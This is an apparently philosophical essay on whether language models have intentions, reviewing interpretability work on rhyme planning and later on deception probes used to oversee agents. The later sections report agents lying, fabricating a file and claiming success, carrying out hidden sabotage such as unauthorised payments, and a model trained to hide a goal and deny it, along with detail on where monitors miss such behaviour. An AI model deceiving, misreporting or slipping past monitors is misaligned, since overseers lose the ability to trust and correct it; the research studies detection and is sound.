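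Suppose Dora has 100 free evenings to write a book. Fifty would be plenty and 20 would be too few, but there is no exact minimum in between. A good book is worth 300 points to her, and an evening out is worth 2 points more than an evening of writing. If she writes on 50 evenings and goes out on the other 50, she gets 300 + (50 × 2) = 400 points. In fact, she goes out every evening and gets 100 × 2 = 200.

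For the first 50 evenings, she could truthfully say she still had plenty of time. From the 81st on, she had at most 20 left, so it was too late and she might as well enjoy herself. She must therefore have gone wrong between the 51st and the 80th. If the book had needed exactly 35 evenings, her mistake would have been going out on the 66th, which left only 34. But since there was no exact minimum, she could say on each of those evenings that one more evening out would not make the difference between a good book and a bad one.

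A good objection is that at least one of Dora's choices was a mistake, even if nobody can tell which. Over those 30 evenings, she lost the chance of a book worth 300 points, an average of 10 points an evening, and gained only 2 points each time. She must therefore have lost 10 points or more on at least one evening. The objection is correct if every additional evening of work has an exact value. But a defender of Tenenbaum can reply that Dora wants to write a good book and need not have a precise view about how much better a book written in 36 evenings is than one written in 35.

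Dora's choices also raise a problem that does not depend on vagueness. If she had stayed in on just one of the hundred evenings, she would have had 198 points and still no book. So each evening out was her best choice given what she did on the others, although together they left her 200 points worse off than she could have been. Someone who objects that she shouldn't treat her own future choices as fixed is asking her to choose each evening as part of a longer course of action, which is close to Tenenbaum's own advice.

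A time-slice theorist like Hedden could look for the mistake in Dora's beliefs. By the 70th evening, she may have told herself dozens of times that she would start tomorrow. She has strong evidence that she won't, so it is unreasonable for her to believe that she will. This is often the right diagnosis of procrastination. It works less well on the 51st evening if Dora had always planned to take the first 50 off, because she has not yet broken any promises to herself.

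In either case, it is hard to judge Dora from a single evening. Suppose Ruth has the same project but writes on 50 evenings, chosen at random. A friend visits one of the two women on a random evening, without knowing which woman it is. If she is out, he learns only that she is twice as likely to be Dora as Ruth. If he visits on ten random evenings and she is always out, he can be almost certain that she is Dora, because Ruth would be out on all ten less than one time in a thousand. Following her closely on one evening out might tell him much less, since both women could sincerely intend to write their books and be spending the evening in a way their plans allow.

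## Plans found inside language models (2022–2026)

Researchers can study a language model far more closely than a neuroscientist can study Ana, because they can record every number it computes, change some of them, and run it again from the same point. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggested that attitudes such as beliefs, desires and intentions might be found in a model's activations if they are occurrent, and in its weights if they are standing, which he calls dispositional.

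### Where the database plan is

Chalmers's mapping works well for what a model learned in training. While a model answers a question about chess, what it has learned about the capital of France is in its weights and affects its activations only when relevant. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) draws the same distinction for beliefs.

The database agent's plan is harder to locate. At step 117, when the agent is handling a date error, the engineer's instruction is still in the context, perhaps along with a list of steps that the agent wrote at the start. Goldstein and Levinstein note that coding agents often write such a list and then follow it. But the plan may have little effect on the new activations at that step, and it isn't in the weights, which stay the same throughout the run and are also used by thousands of people with other tasks.

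Chalmers could add the context as a third place without changing much of his view. In 1998 he and Andy Clark argued that a man with a failing memory can have a belief written in his notebook, provided he relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory. A language model agent relies on its context at least as heavily.

The best candidate for the agent's standing intention is the context and the weights together, rather than the text alone. The list guides the agent's work because the weights make the model respond to it in a certain way. A copy of the list in the engineer's inbox would not be a standing intention, just as a copy of one of Rao and Georgeff's stacks in a log file would not be. If somebody deleted the instruction and the notes at step 117, the agent might fix the date error, but it would have no reason to copy the next table.

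### Keeping a plan or working it out again

Some plans are not written down. When a model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it has to end on a suitable word, but the text so far does not specify that word. The model might choose the word early and keep it, or work out what would rhyme each time it produces a token.

The model could keep the word because activations remain available after the model computes them. The program running the model normally keeps earlier tokens' activations in memory. Parts of the network called attention heads copy information from them into the current token's activations, so something the model computes at the end of the first line can influence every word of the second.

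Yet the text and the weights together determine all these activations. If the program running an unaltered model deleted them halfway through a line, it could recompute them from the text and carry on as before, so storing them only saves computation. By contrast, if every trace of Monday's decision vanished from Ana's brain, a transcript of all she had heard and said that week might not be enough to restore it.

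The model may plan the couplet once, at an early token, and use the result at later tokens, or it may repeatedly work out the plan from the original words.

### A rabbit or a habit

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it". The model's second line compared hunger to "a starving rabbit". To see how the model produced this line, they replaced parts of the network with simplified versions made of features, components that people can often interpret. A feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

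When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. By adding a pattern for "green", they could also make the model end the line with that word, although it doesn't rhyme. The earlier words in the line changed too. A line ending in "rabbit" compared the hunger to an animal, while a line ending in "habit" called the hunger a powerful habit.

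This is roughly what we would expect of an intention. The "rabbit" feature affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, just as Ana's plan to fly affects what she does on Wednesday as well as on Friday. But Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders cannot inspect.

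Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models, with between 1 and 32 billion weights, using a simpler method. They collected lines that ended in each of ten sounds. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they took a model's average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5:

v = 1.5 × (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

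They then added v to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line, a technique called steering. In nearly all the models, the second line rhymed with the new sound about as often as it had rhymed with the old one without steering. For example, after a first line about a house of reddish brick, one model would have written that the house had endured "every trick". With steering, it favoured "sun and rain".

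Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Although nothing in the remaining text called for a rhyme, every model supplied a word with the original sound more often than chance. When the line had been steered toward a new sound, the models supplied words with that sound at similar rates.

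They found the same kind of preparation in answers to questions. A model that is going to answer "an eye" has to write "an" first. When they steered the models at the question mark towards an answer like "heart", all 23 wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. This is good evidence that an upcoming word can affect the one before it, although here the model has to look only a word or so ahead.

The rhyming results are harder to interpret, because in most models steering worked only at the last word of the first line. Steering there is much like changing the word itself. If somebody replaced "brick" with "pain" on a poet's page, his next line would rhyme with "pain" whether or not he had planned it. The changes to the earlier words of the second line are better evidence of planning, but a model could also produce them by looking back at the rhyme word for each new token and working out where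 the line might end. Steering at the line break had a marked effect in only two models, Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

### Information that a model does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied 14 models from three families to compare the information present at the line break with the information the models use. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. They then tested the probes on 200 more couplets. These probes did far better than probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than guessing from word frequency. In the largest model of each family, the rhyme was clearly easier to read from the activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the next line.

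They then ran each model on pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at the line break from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. A model that had stored its rhyme at the line break and was relying on it should then have written a second line that rhymed with "fear".

Copying the activations at the line break changed the rhyme 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B (95% interval, 48% to 78%), but made almost no difference in the other 13 models. Copying the activations at the rhyme word itself worked well in all but the smallest models. Most of the models were therefore relying on the rhyme word while they wrote, even when a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. A researcher who used only the probes might have concluded that these models had a plan at the line break and were following it.

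Gemma-3-27B provides the best evidence of a stored plan. Ma and Rui identified the five attention heads that move information from the rhyme word to the line break. When they altered only what these heads moved, the rhyme changed 57% of the time, about 90% of the full effect. They used only five pairs of lines, and the success rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. A steering test with more data gave consistent results.

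Gemma-3-27B may store something less definite than a word. The experiment changed the sound of the ending, and many words have that sound. The plan could be to end with something that rhymes with "fear", leaving the choice between "appear" and "near" for later. Bratman would call this a partial plan, like Ana's plan to stay in Boston before she has chosen a hotel.

In Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that, at every token of the second line, drew on the rhyme at the end of the first. The heads made a significant difference only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line. In four examples, changing these two heads alone reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering. So the rhyme seems to be available to the model throughout the line but to change what it writes only at those points. Similarly, Ana's intention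 makes no difference to her budget on Tuesday but rules out lunch on Friday.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested how firmly the words before a rhyme commit a model to it. They steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, kept the resulting words, then removed the steering and let the models finish. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, which suggests that the earlier words did not firmly commit them to the new one. That figure apparently includes words that share only a vowel sound with the original rhyme.

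Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models plan forward but not backward, meaning that they represent the coming rhyme but do not choose the earlier words to lead up to it. Maar and colleagues found evidence of backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen models. The results conflict less than they seem to, since a line can favour one ending and still leave room for another. But they suggest that when a Qwen model reaches the end of the line, it relies more on the first line than on a plan built into the words it has just written.

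### Words put in a model's mouth

When a language model says what it intended, it is usually impossible to tell whether it is drawing on its activations or its text, because an unaltered model's activations follow from its text. Researchers at Anthropic separated the two by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. They inserted a word that didn't fit at the start of a model's reply, such as "bread" in a conversation about a picture, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if they added a pattern for "bread" to its activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant it, and might give a reason.

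The text was the same in both cases, so the earlier activations must have made the difference. The model may check a word against traces of what it was about to write, a little as Ana can say what she intends without studying her own behaviour. Or the added pattern may only have made bread seem relevant to the conversation, so the word no longer looked like a mistake. Either way, the model's answer was wrong, because the researchers had chosen the word. A model's statement that it intended something is therefore weak evidence that it did, unless we also know how the words got there.

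### Just before the first word

Activations can contain information about a whole reply before the reply begins. Dong and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from the end of a prompt and could predict features of the response, such as its length. But such a prediction may not reveal a plan. A request for an essay usually gets a long answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting what the user asked for. The same doubt arose about the brain activity that predicted which button Soon's participants would press. Ma and Rui's experiments strengthen this doubt, since most of their models did not use the information the probes found.

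*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) defines a model's "intention state" as its activations at the final token of the prompt, immediately before it picks its first word. The "collapse" is the step from this rich state to a single sequence of words. Vera does not claim that models have conscious intentions, and offers the definition as a way to measure what a model brings to its answer. This is the most strictly momentary account in this literature, because it identifies the intention with the model's state at a single moment and leaves out everything afterward.

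One of Vera's measurements is entropy, which is a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If p(w) is the probability that the reply begins with w, the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Vera acknowledges that entropy measures how spread out the possible next words are and doesn't directly measure uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model is certain to answer "Paris" but is equally likely to begin with "The" or "It". The entropy of its first word is 1 bit. If another model always begins with "Let", the entropy of its first word is 0, even if it could still reach many different conclusions.

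Vera also trained probes to predict from this state whether the answer would be correct. They beat chance for some combinations of model and task but not for others. Even a perfect probe of this kind would not show what a model intends. Similarly, a doctor who examined Ana on Thursday might predict that she would be too ill to catch her plane without learning where she meant to go.

The main problem with the definition appears when a model reasons in writing. Vera gave three models 200 questions from each of three tests and compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 47.3%, but most of the gain came from one set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell on a set of multiple-choice questions. When reasoning helps a model reach an answer, the model has presumably not settled on that answer before its first word. At that point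 it could have at most an intention to work on the problem, just as Ana intended on Monday to get to the airport before she had chosen between the bus and a taxi.

A defender could take a new reading before each of the database agent's 200 steps. This would show how the agent's state changes, but the definition doesn't specify what would make the states at steps 5 and 117 parts of one intention to move the database. The obvious reasons to treat them as one intention are that the same instruction and notes shape both states and that both contribute to the same result, but neither snapshot includes these facts.

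### Williams's comparison with human intentions

The philosopher Iwan Williams has compared findings about language models with the commitment to plans that Bratman described. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*, he discussed two candidates for this kind of commitment. One is a feature that pushes a model towards a certain output, like the one Lindsey and colleagues found for "rabbit". The other is a function vector, a pattern of activations that makes a model perform a certain task.

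Eric Todd and colleagues found function vectors by giving models examples to continue. If a prompt reads "rich, poor, young, old, up", a model is likely to add "down". They extracted a pattern that helps a model find opposites, and added it while the model processed the word "common" on its own. The model answered "rare", although nothing in the prompt had asked for an opposite.

Both candidates seem to direct what a model does, as an intention should. But Williams sees two complications. First, a model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and a feature active during that time is not yet producing output. Second, much of a model's training consists of predicting text that other people wrote. Training may have favoured the "rabbit" feature because it helps predict where somebody else's line is going. Its original function would then have been closer to forecasting than to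 intending. I don't think this is a serious obstacle, because a feature that now guides the model's own lines can direct them even if it first developed for another purpose.

The candidates also do fairly well on abstraction and distance in time. The function vector for opposites works for any suitable word, much as Ana can intend to find a hotel without having a particular one in mind. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports Williams's finding that both candidates can concern something at least ten tokens ahead. Ten tokens is about a line of verse, which is short compared with Ana's four days, but a plan written in the context can guide an agent for much longer.

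Williams called the case for planning "fairly strong", with some caveats. The aim of rhyming with "grab it" activates features for "rabbit" and "habit", which are means to that end, and these features affect which words the model writes before the rhyme.

Williams found commitment the weakest point. At the line break, features for several possible endings are active together, and they all seem to influence what the model writes. The program then picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt might usually produce a line ending in "rabbit" but sometimes one ending in "habit". An intention is supposed to settle which ending to write, but Williams thinks the features bias the outcome without committing the model to it.

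His overall verdict is mixed, and he doubts there is a clean yes-or-no answer to whether these models have intentions. He and his co-authors are more positive in a paper about AI and art, listed on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, which argues that three kinds of intention that artists might need could all arise in at least some generative models.

### Is "habit" a fallback?

Friedman and Duede think Williams may have been too quick to deny commitment. Drawing on work by the philosopher Sarah Paul, they point out that people often keep a Plan B in mind while carrying out Plan A, and that the backup can affect how they do it. Ana might book a refundable flight so that she can take the train if there is a strike, yet be no less committed to flying. A model that keeps "habit" available while working toward "rabbit" may be doing something similar.

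They are right that an active alternative doesn't rule out commitment. But a fallback is meant for when the first plan fails. Ana will take the train only if something goes wrong with the flight, whereas a model may write "habit" when "rabbit" would have fitted. If Ana drew lots at her front door to choose between the plane and the train, we would say she had not made up her mind. Researchers could test whether "habit" is a fallback by checking whether a model writes it mainly when they block "rabbit", or just as readily when both words are available.

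The random draw also casts doubt on looking for commitment in the activations alone. An engineer can set the program to pick the most probable token every time. The line would then end the same way on every run, even though the activations at the line break would be the same as before. So whether the system settles on one ending depends partly on how the program picks tokens.

The words the model has already written also narrow what can sensibly follow, because they stay in the context. Once it has compared the hunger to something "starving", "habit" hardly fits. This kind of commitment was weak in the Qwen models, which could often return to their old rhyme, but it may be much stronger when an agent writes down a list of steps and consults it for the rest of a task.

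### Does only behaviour decide?

More broadly, Friedman and Duede think we can rule out rival explanations of an internal state only by observing how the system behaves in many contexts. For example, a lawyer may doubt her client's story but take it for granted while she prepares his defence. Bratman would say she accepts the story without believing it. A probe that detected whether she was treating the story as true might give the same result for belief and acceptance. To tell them apart, we would have to change what was at stake, perhaps by asking her to lend the client her own money.

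For a language model, they suggest varying the prompt, the tools, how much of the conversation remains in the context, and even the training. This would help if a probe found a pattern that is active whenever the database agent copies tables. The pattern might represent the goal of moving the database, or only that copying is under way. If the engineer tells the agent that the company has cancelled the move, a pattern that represents the agent's goal should change even if the agent still has to finish copying one table.

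But behaviour doesn't decide everything either. Gemma-3-27B and the largest Qwen model can both finish a couplet with a rhyme, and nobody would have guessed from their poems alone that one was relying on the line break and the other on the rhyme word. Ma and Rui had to change the models' activations to find out. They judged the result by what the models then wrote, which supports Friedman and Duede's view that internal evidence needs behavioural evidence, but not the stronger view that observing behaviour would have been enough.

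### Representations and stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein consider two things that beliefs, desires and intentions seem to require, and reach a different verdict on each. The first is internal representations of the world, and they think the evidence that language models have these is quite strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then use probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

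Goldstein and Levinstein regard it as an open question whether models also have stable dispositions to act. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein are cautious because a user sets the agent's goals, each session usually starts afresh, and an agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions with no unified set of goals behind it.

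Some of these reasons are weaker when the question is about a single intention rather than a whole mind. Ana could still have intended to go to Boston if her employer had told her to go. Her intention also had to last only until Friday, so the fact that the database agent will keep nothing after step 200 is no reason to deny that it has an intention.

Instability is more worrying, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider it potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave very differently. They suggest that each session might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour. If each session is a separate agent, the database agent could have an intention that no other session shares, but its behaviour would still need to be stable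 within the session. An engineer could test this by restarting the agent many times from step 117, rewording the date error each time. If the agent went back to copying tables whenever it had dealt with the error, it would have the kind of disposition that an intention requires. If some wordings made it spend the remaining 83 steps fixing dates, its earlier progress would be much weaker evidence that it had intended to move the database.

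## What a reading of activations shows and misses (2024–2026)

An engineer could learn a lot about the database agent by restarting it many times from step 117, but she could hardly do this at every step of every run. A probe takes far less computation because it uses numbers the model already computes, and it can give a score while the agent is still working. Most research on probes for oversight concerns deception, because overseers most need to know about the aims an agent hides.

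### Training a deception probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common method. Researchers instruct a model to pretend to be an honest person, then feed in a simple statement, such as one about the size of blue whales, as if the model had written it. They do the same with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. They ignore the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot succeed by noticing whether the statement turned out to be true. The probe is a formula that turns the activations at the other tokens into a probability that the model was under the deceptive instruction:

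p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at a token, and w·h is the sum of those activations, each multiplied by a weight. Training chooses the weights and the constant b so that p is high under the deceptive instruction and low under the honest one. To check a new reply, researchers average w·h + b over its tokens and flag it if the average exceeds a threshold.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues introduced this method in 2025. They trained their probe only on a model pretending to be honest or deceptive about simple facts, yet it had an AUROC above 0.96 on several tests, including one in which a model concealed insider trading.

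The probe did much less well elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues tried it on ten sets of replies from Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC was 98.4% when prompts explicitly told the model to convince the user of something false, but only 37.4%, worse than guessing, when the model was under pressure to lie. In one of the latter conversations, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

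Natarajan and colleagues then trained other probes with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment and lying under pressure. The best all-round probe raised the average AUROC from 68.9% to 72.1%. Picking the best specialised probe for each set raised it to 79.7%, but this overstates how well the method works, because they picked the probes after seeing the results. When they picked the best probe using half the examples, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Specialised probes can therefore help, provided the overseer knows what kind of lie to expect.

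The activations nearly always contained the information needed to detect a lie. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on some examples from a set and tested it on others from the same set, its AUROC was at least 99.3% on nine of the ten sets. But a pattern that reveals one kind of lie may not reveal another.

A probe may even rate lies as more honest than honest answers. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on a model that falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. A standard probe usually made this mistake, with an AUROC of 13%. A probe trained on lies of this kind, which read the activations after a follow-up question, reached 95%. An overseer who knew about the problem could reverse the first probe's scores, but the probe would then fail on the lies it had originally detected.

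Natarajan and colleagues think that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of what a model says. Their evidence is that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. This is good evidence that the facts matter little, but the probes are not necessarily detecting intent, because each learned to recognise a model told to pretend. An actor playing a swindler has the character's lies in mind all evening without meaning to deceive anyone. The standard probe's results support this concern, since it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

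### Catching sabotage under way

Better training data can overcome some of these failures. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. They avoided the question of intent by looking only for statements that a model believes to be false.

To monitor an agent, they added a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores when the supplied answer was "No" and when it was "Yes". In the tests, a hidden instruction told the agent to carry out a harmful side task, such as sending $5,000 to a particular account, during its ordinary work. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. With a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps, one probe on the largest Qwen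 model caught 73% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards.

In an example run, the probe's score passed the threshold only when the agent began the side task, although the instruction had been in the context from the start. The question was about what the agent had done, so "No" was the true answer until the sabotage began, even if the agent had intended it all along. Hollinsworth and colleagues also counted the earlier steps as harmless when they calculated the AUROC, so a probe that detected the plan in advance would have had a lower AUROC.

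The 98.7% figure therefore measures how well the probe detects sabotage that has begun. To look for a future-directed intention, researchers could ask whether the agent is *going to* do anything the user did not ask for, and treat the steps between the instruction and the first harmful action as positive cases.

### Whose intention is it?

A probe may detect an intention that a language model represents but does not have, because the model processes a great deal of text about what people want. Similarly, suppose Ana's husband knows that she intends to fly to Boston on Friday. A neuroscientist who found a pattern for "flying to Boston on Friday" in his brain would be wrong to conclude that he was going.

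In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) studied how models represent their users' intentions. In each pair of messages, a user shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Both messages ended with the same words, and only the beginning showed whether the user wanted appreciation or criticism. In a small Qwen model, a probe trained on some wordings and tested on others identified what the user wanted every time, while a classifier based only on which words appeared did no better than guessing. Yet when users wanted appreciation, the model gave it without unrequested advice only 65% of the time.

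So the model represented the user's intention more reliably than it acted on it. Kwon found the representation in all six models tested this way, but only three of them often gave unwanted advice. Two models not yet trained to follow instructions also represented the intention, with 99% accuracy. They may have learned to do this by predicting text written by people with many different aims.

A representation may affect what the model does without belonging to the model's own intention. Kwon also steered the small Qwen model towards "wants appreciation", and it gave appreciation without advice 98% of the time. The same steering made it withhold criticism from most users who had asked for it. One explanation is that steering changed what the model took the users to want. Similarly, Ana's husband might drive her to the airport because he knows about her trip, and stay at home if somebody convinced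 him she had cancelled it. His belief about her intention affects what he does, but he has no intention to fly.

Suppose the database agent reads an old log in which an administrator wrote that he planned to delete some tables. A probe for plans to delete tables might respond at that step. If the agent only represents the administrator's plan, altering that representation should change what the agent says about the log but not what it does to the tables. The test is harder to apply when the plan is the engineer's, because a helpful agent usually adopts the engineer's aims as its own. The agent's plans then differ from the engineer's mainly when the agent does something the engineer does not want.

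In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on activations from a model that had not written the false reports. They gave agents everyday tasks under various kinds of pressure. One agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. To test the probes, Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read GLM's activations. The probes could detect false reports this way, which may be useful for monitoring, but it isn't evidence about what was going on inside Gemini.

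### The highest score and the average

A probe produces hundreds of scores or more over a long run, and an overseer needs some way to combine them. Zhang and colleagues used the highest token score as the score for the whole run, while others use the average.

Suppose a probe scores the database agent at each of its 200 steps. If the agent has no hidden aim, the scores are independent random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the 200 scores then has a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.071.

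Now suppose that a hidden aim adds 3 to the score at a single step, when the agent copies customers' details to an outside server. This raises the average by only 3/200 = 0.015. Measured in standard deviations, the change is:

z = 0.015 / 0.071 = 0.21

Nobody would notice this. The highest score is more likely to reveal the theft, but it also causes false alarms. Noise alone passes 3 at any given step with a probability of 0.00135, so the chance that it does so somewhere in the run is:

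1 − (1 − 0.00135)^200 = 0.24

An overseer who raised an alarm whenever a score passed 3 would therefore do so in 24% of innocent runs.

A hidden aim could instead add 0.3 at every step, perhaps because the agent slightly favours one supplier in everything it sets up. At any one step, this is too small to distinguish from noise. But it raises the average by 0.3, which is 0.3/0.071 = 4.2 standard deviations, and noise alone would almost never raise it that much.

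For a fair comparison, we can set each method's threshold so that it raises an alarm in 1% of innocent runs:

| What the hidden aim adds to the scores | Caught by the average | Caught by the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 at one step | 2% | 19% |
| 5 at one step | 2% | 87% |
| 0.3 at every step | 97% | 3% |

The highest score is therefore better for detecting an intention that shows strongly for a moment, such as when the agent acts on it, while the average is better for detecting an aim that slightly affects everything the agent does. A score of 3 at a single step is hard to catch with either measure, because over 200 steps there are many chances for noise to produce a similar score.

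Experiments on shorter texts fit this pattern. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that averaging over all the tokens did not make it harder to detect a review's sentiment, which usually runs through the whole text, but did make truthfulness harder to detect. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that using the highest score worked better than using the average for finding made-up claims in long answers. On one model, the advantage grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, as we would expect if averaging hid a few false claims among many true ones.

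*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a compromise in which the scores are averaged within short windows and the highest average is used. If a hidden aim adds 1 to the score at 20 successive steps, the average for those steps rises by 4.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 for the whole-run average. But to choose the window length, the overseer has to guess how long the aim will show.

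Assuming independent noise makes averaging look more effective than it is. If the agent is working on security software, for example, words like "attack" and "password" may raise its scores throughout the run. Suppose the noise at any two steps has a correlation of just 0.1. The standard deviation of the average is then √(0.1 + 0.9/200), or about 0.32, so an aim that adds 0.3 at every step raises the average by only 0.9 standard deviations. A longer run would hardly help, because averaging cannot remove noise that all the steps share.

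False alarms also add up in real tests. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false statements had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught only 18.9% of the runs with false statements at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless turns. Catching all of those runs meant flagging 5% of harmless turns. Their agents took 16 turns on average. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 5% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 56% of honest 16-turn runs (1 − 0.95^16).

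As with Ana, we cannot tell what an intention is from the number of readings an observer needs. An aim that adds 0.3 at every step might be wholly present in the agent each time, and the overseer may need 200 readings only because each one is noisy.

### Predicting a lie before the agent tells it

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, tried to predict deception from the steps that led up to it. They gave an agent based on Qwen3-14B some tasks it could not complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. They did not tell it to lie. Sometimes it reported the problem, and sometimes it made up a result or a file. They used 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, half of them deceptive.

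In each run, they found the decisive step, where the agent first did something that revealed whether it would be honest. They averaged only the activations from before that step, first over the tokens in each step and then over the steps. A detector compared this average with those from honest and deceptive training runs, and gave a higher score the closer the average was to the deceptive ones.

The AUROC was 89.4% when the average included every step before the decisive one, and 90.4% when Li and colleagues left out the last seven of those steps. Detectors trained with one cut-off usually had an AUROC above 80% when tested on the others, so honest and deceptive runs seem to have differed in similar ways for some time before the agent lied.

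This doesn't mean that the signal was just as strong seven steps earlier, because the two figures may describe different mixtures of tasks. Only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one can be included once seven are removed, and the longer runs came mainly from tasks with several stages. Deception may have been easier to predict in some tasks than in others.

Li and colleagues also tested their detectors on the opening steps of each run, adding one step at a time. The average AUROC was 51.2% with only the first step, close to guessing, and 80.0% with the first ten. They concluded that the signs of deception build up as the agent works.

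That is plausible, but they reused detectors trained on activations averaged up to, or close to, the decisive step instead of training new ones. Activations at the first step, when an agent is usually just reading the task, may differ a lot from such an average, and a detector can fail on unfamiliar activations even if they contain the information. For example, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probes trained on the last token of a text did worse when researchers applied them to every token and took the highest score. That doesn't show that probes trained on all the tokens would have failed.

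We can estimate how much of the improvement could come from averaging alone. If deceptive runs differ from honest ones by d standard deviations at every step, and the noise is independent, the average of k steps gives:

AUROC = Φ(d√(k/2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. To reach an AUROC of 80% after ten steps, d must be about 0.38, which would give about 60% after the first step, but Li and colleagues found 51.2%. A constant signal is therefore a poor explanation unless their detectors were badly suited to the first step. Training a detector on first steps alone would show whether they were.

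The first step might also contain little information because the agent has not yet discovered that anything is wrong. Li and colleagues set the program to pick the most probable token every time, so the same task with the same tool results should always lead to the same run. In that sense, the lie was settled at the start, along with everything else the agent did. But it would be odd to say that the agent intended to lie about a missing file before it had looked for the file.

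Prediction improved as Li and colleagues averaged over more steps, but the first step was the only one they tested by itself. They did not compare, say, the eighth step alone with the average of the first eight, so their results don't show that an average detects anything a later snapshot would miss. The improvement may appeal to someone who thinks that intentions are spread over time, but a state that began at the fifth step and was wholly present from then on could have produced it too.

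Steering provides the more useful result for someone who thinks that intentions are inner states. Li and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations in honest and deceptive runs. When the detector predicted deception, they added twice this difference to the model's activations as it continued the task. Of 216 runs that would have been deceptive, 121 (56.0%) became honest and 7 became unusable. Over the whole test set, the share of honest runs rose from 50.0% to 71.6%.

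So changing the activations changed what the agent went on to do, as we would expect if they included a state leading it towards deception. But the steering continued while the agent generated the rest of its text, so it did not test the effect of the state at one moment. The detector had also wrongly flagged 48 runs that would have been honest, and 13 of them became deceptive under steering that was meant to promote honesty. Some of the 121 successes may likewise have come from simply disturbing the agent. Steering with random changes of the same size, as Kwon did for users' intentions, would help separate the two effects.

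Even a perfect prediction would not show that the agent intended to lie. Li and colleagues labelled each run by what the agent did, and they warn that the signals are not direct evidence of deceptive intent. The detector may have picked up a tendency to guess when information is missing, just as the early brain activity in Soon's experiment may have been only a leaning towards one button. Such an agent could be likely to invent a result long before it had any plan to deceive the user.

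### A disposition that nothing has activated

All these methods depend on the model doing something related to its aim while researchers record its activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that did this only with some users. When its instructions identified a user as a business customer, it recommended renting computer chips from a fictional company called Bird Labs, and it denied having this goal when asked. When the instructions identified the user as a user of the free service, it behaved like the original model.

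With business customers, the probe distinguished the false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 99.7%, and it caught 94% of the lies when it flagged 2% of honest answers. With free users, the model denied the same goal, but the AUROC fell to 75% and the probe caught only 2% of the denials. The weights were the same in both cases, so if standing attitudes are in the weights, as Chalmers suggested, the model kept its goal with free users even though the probe hardly ever detected it.

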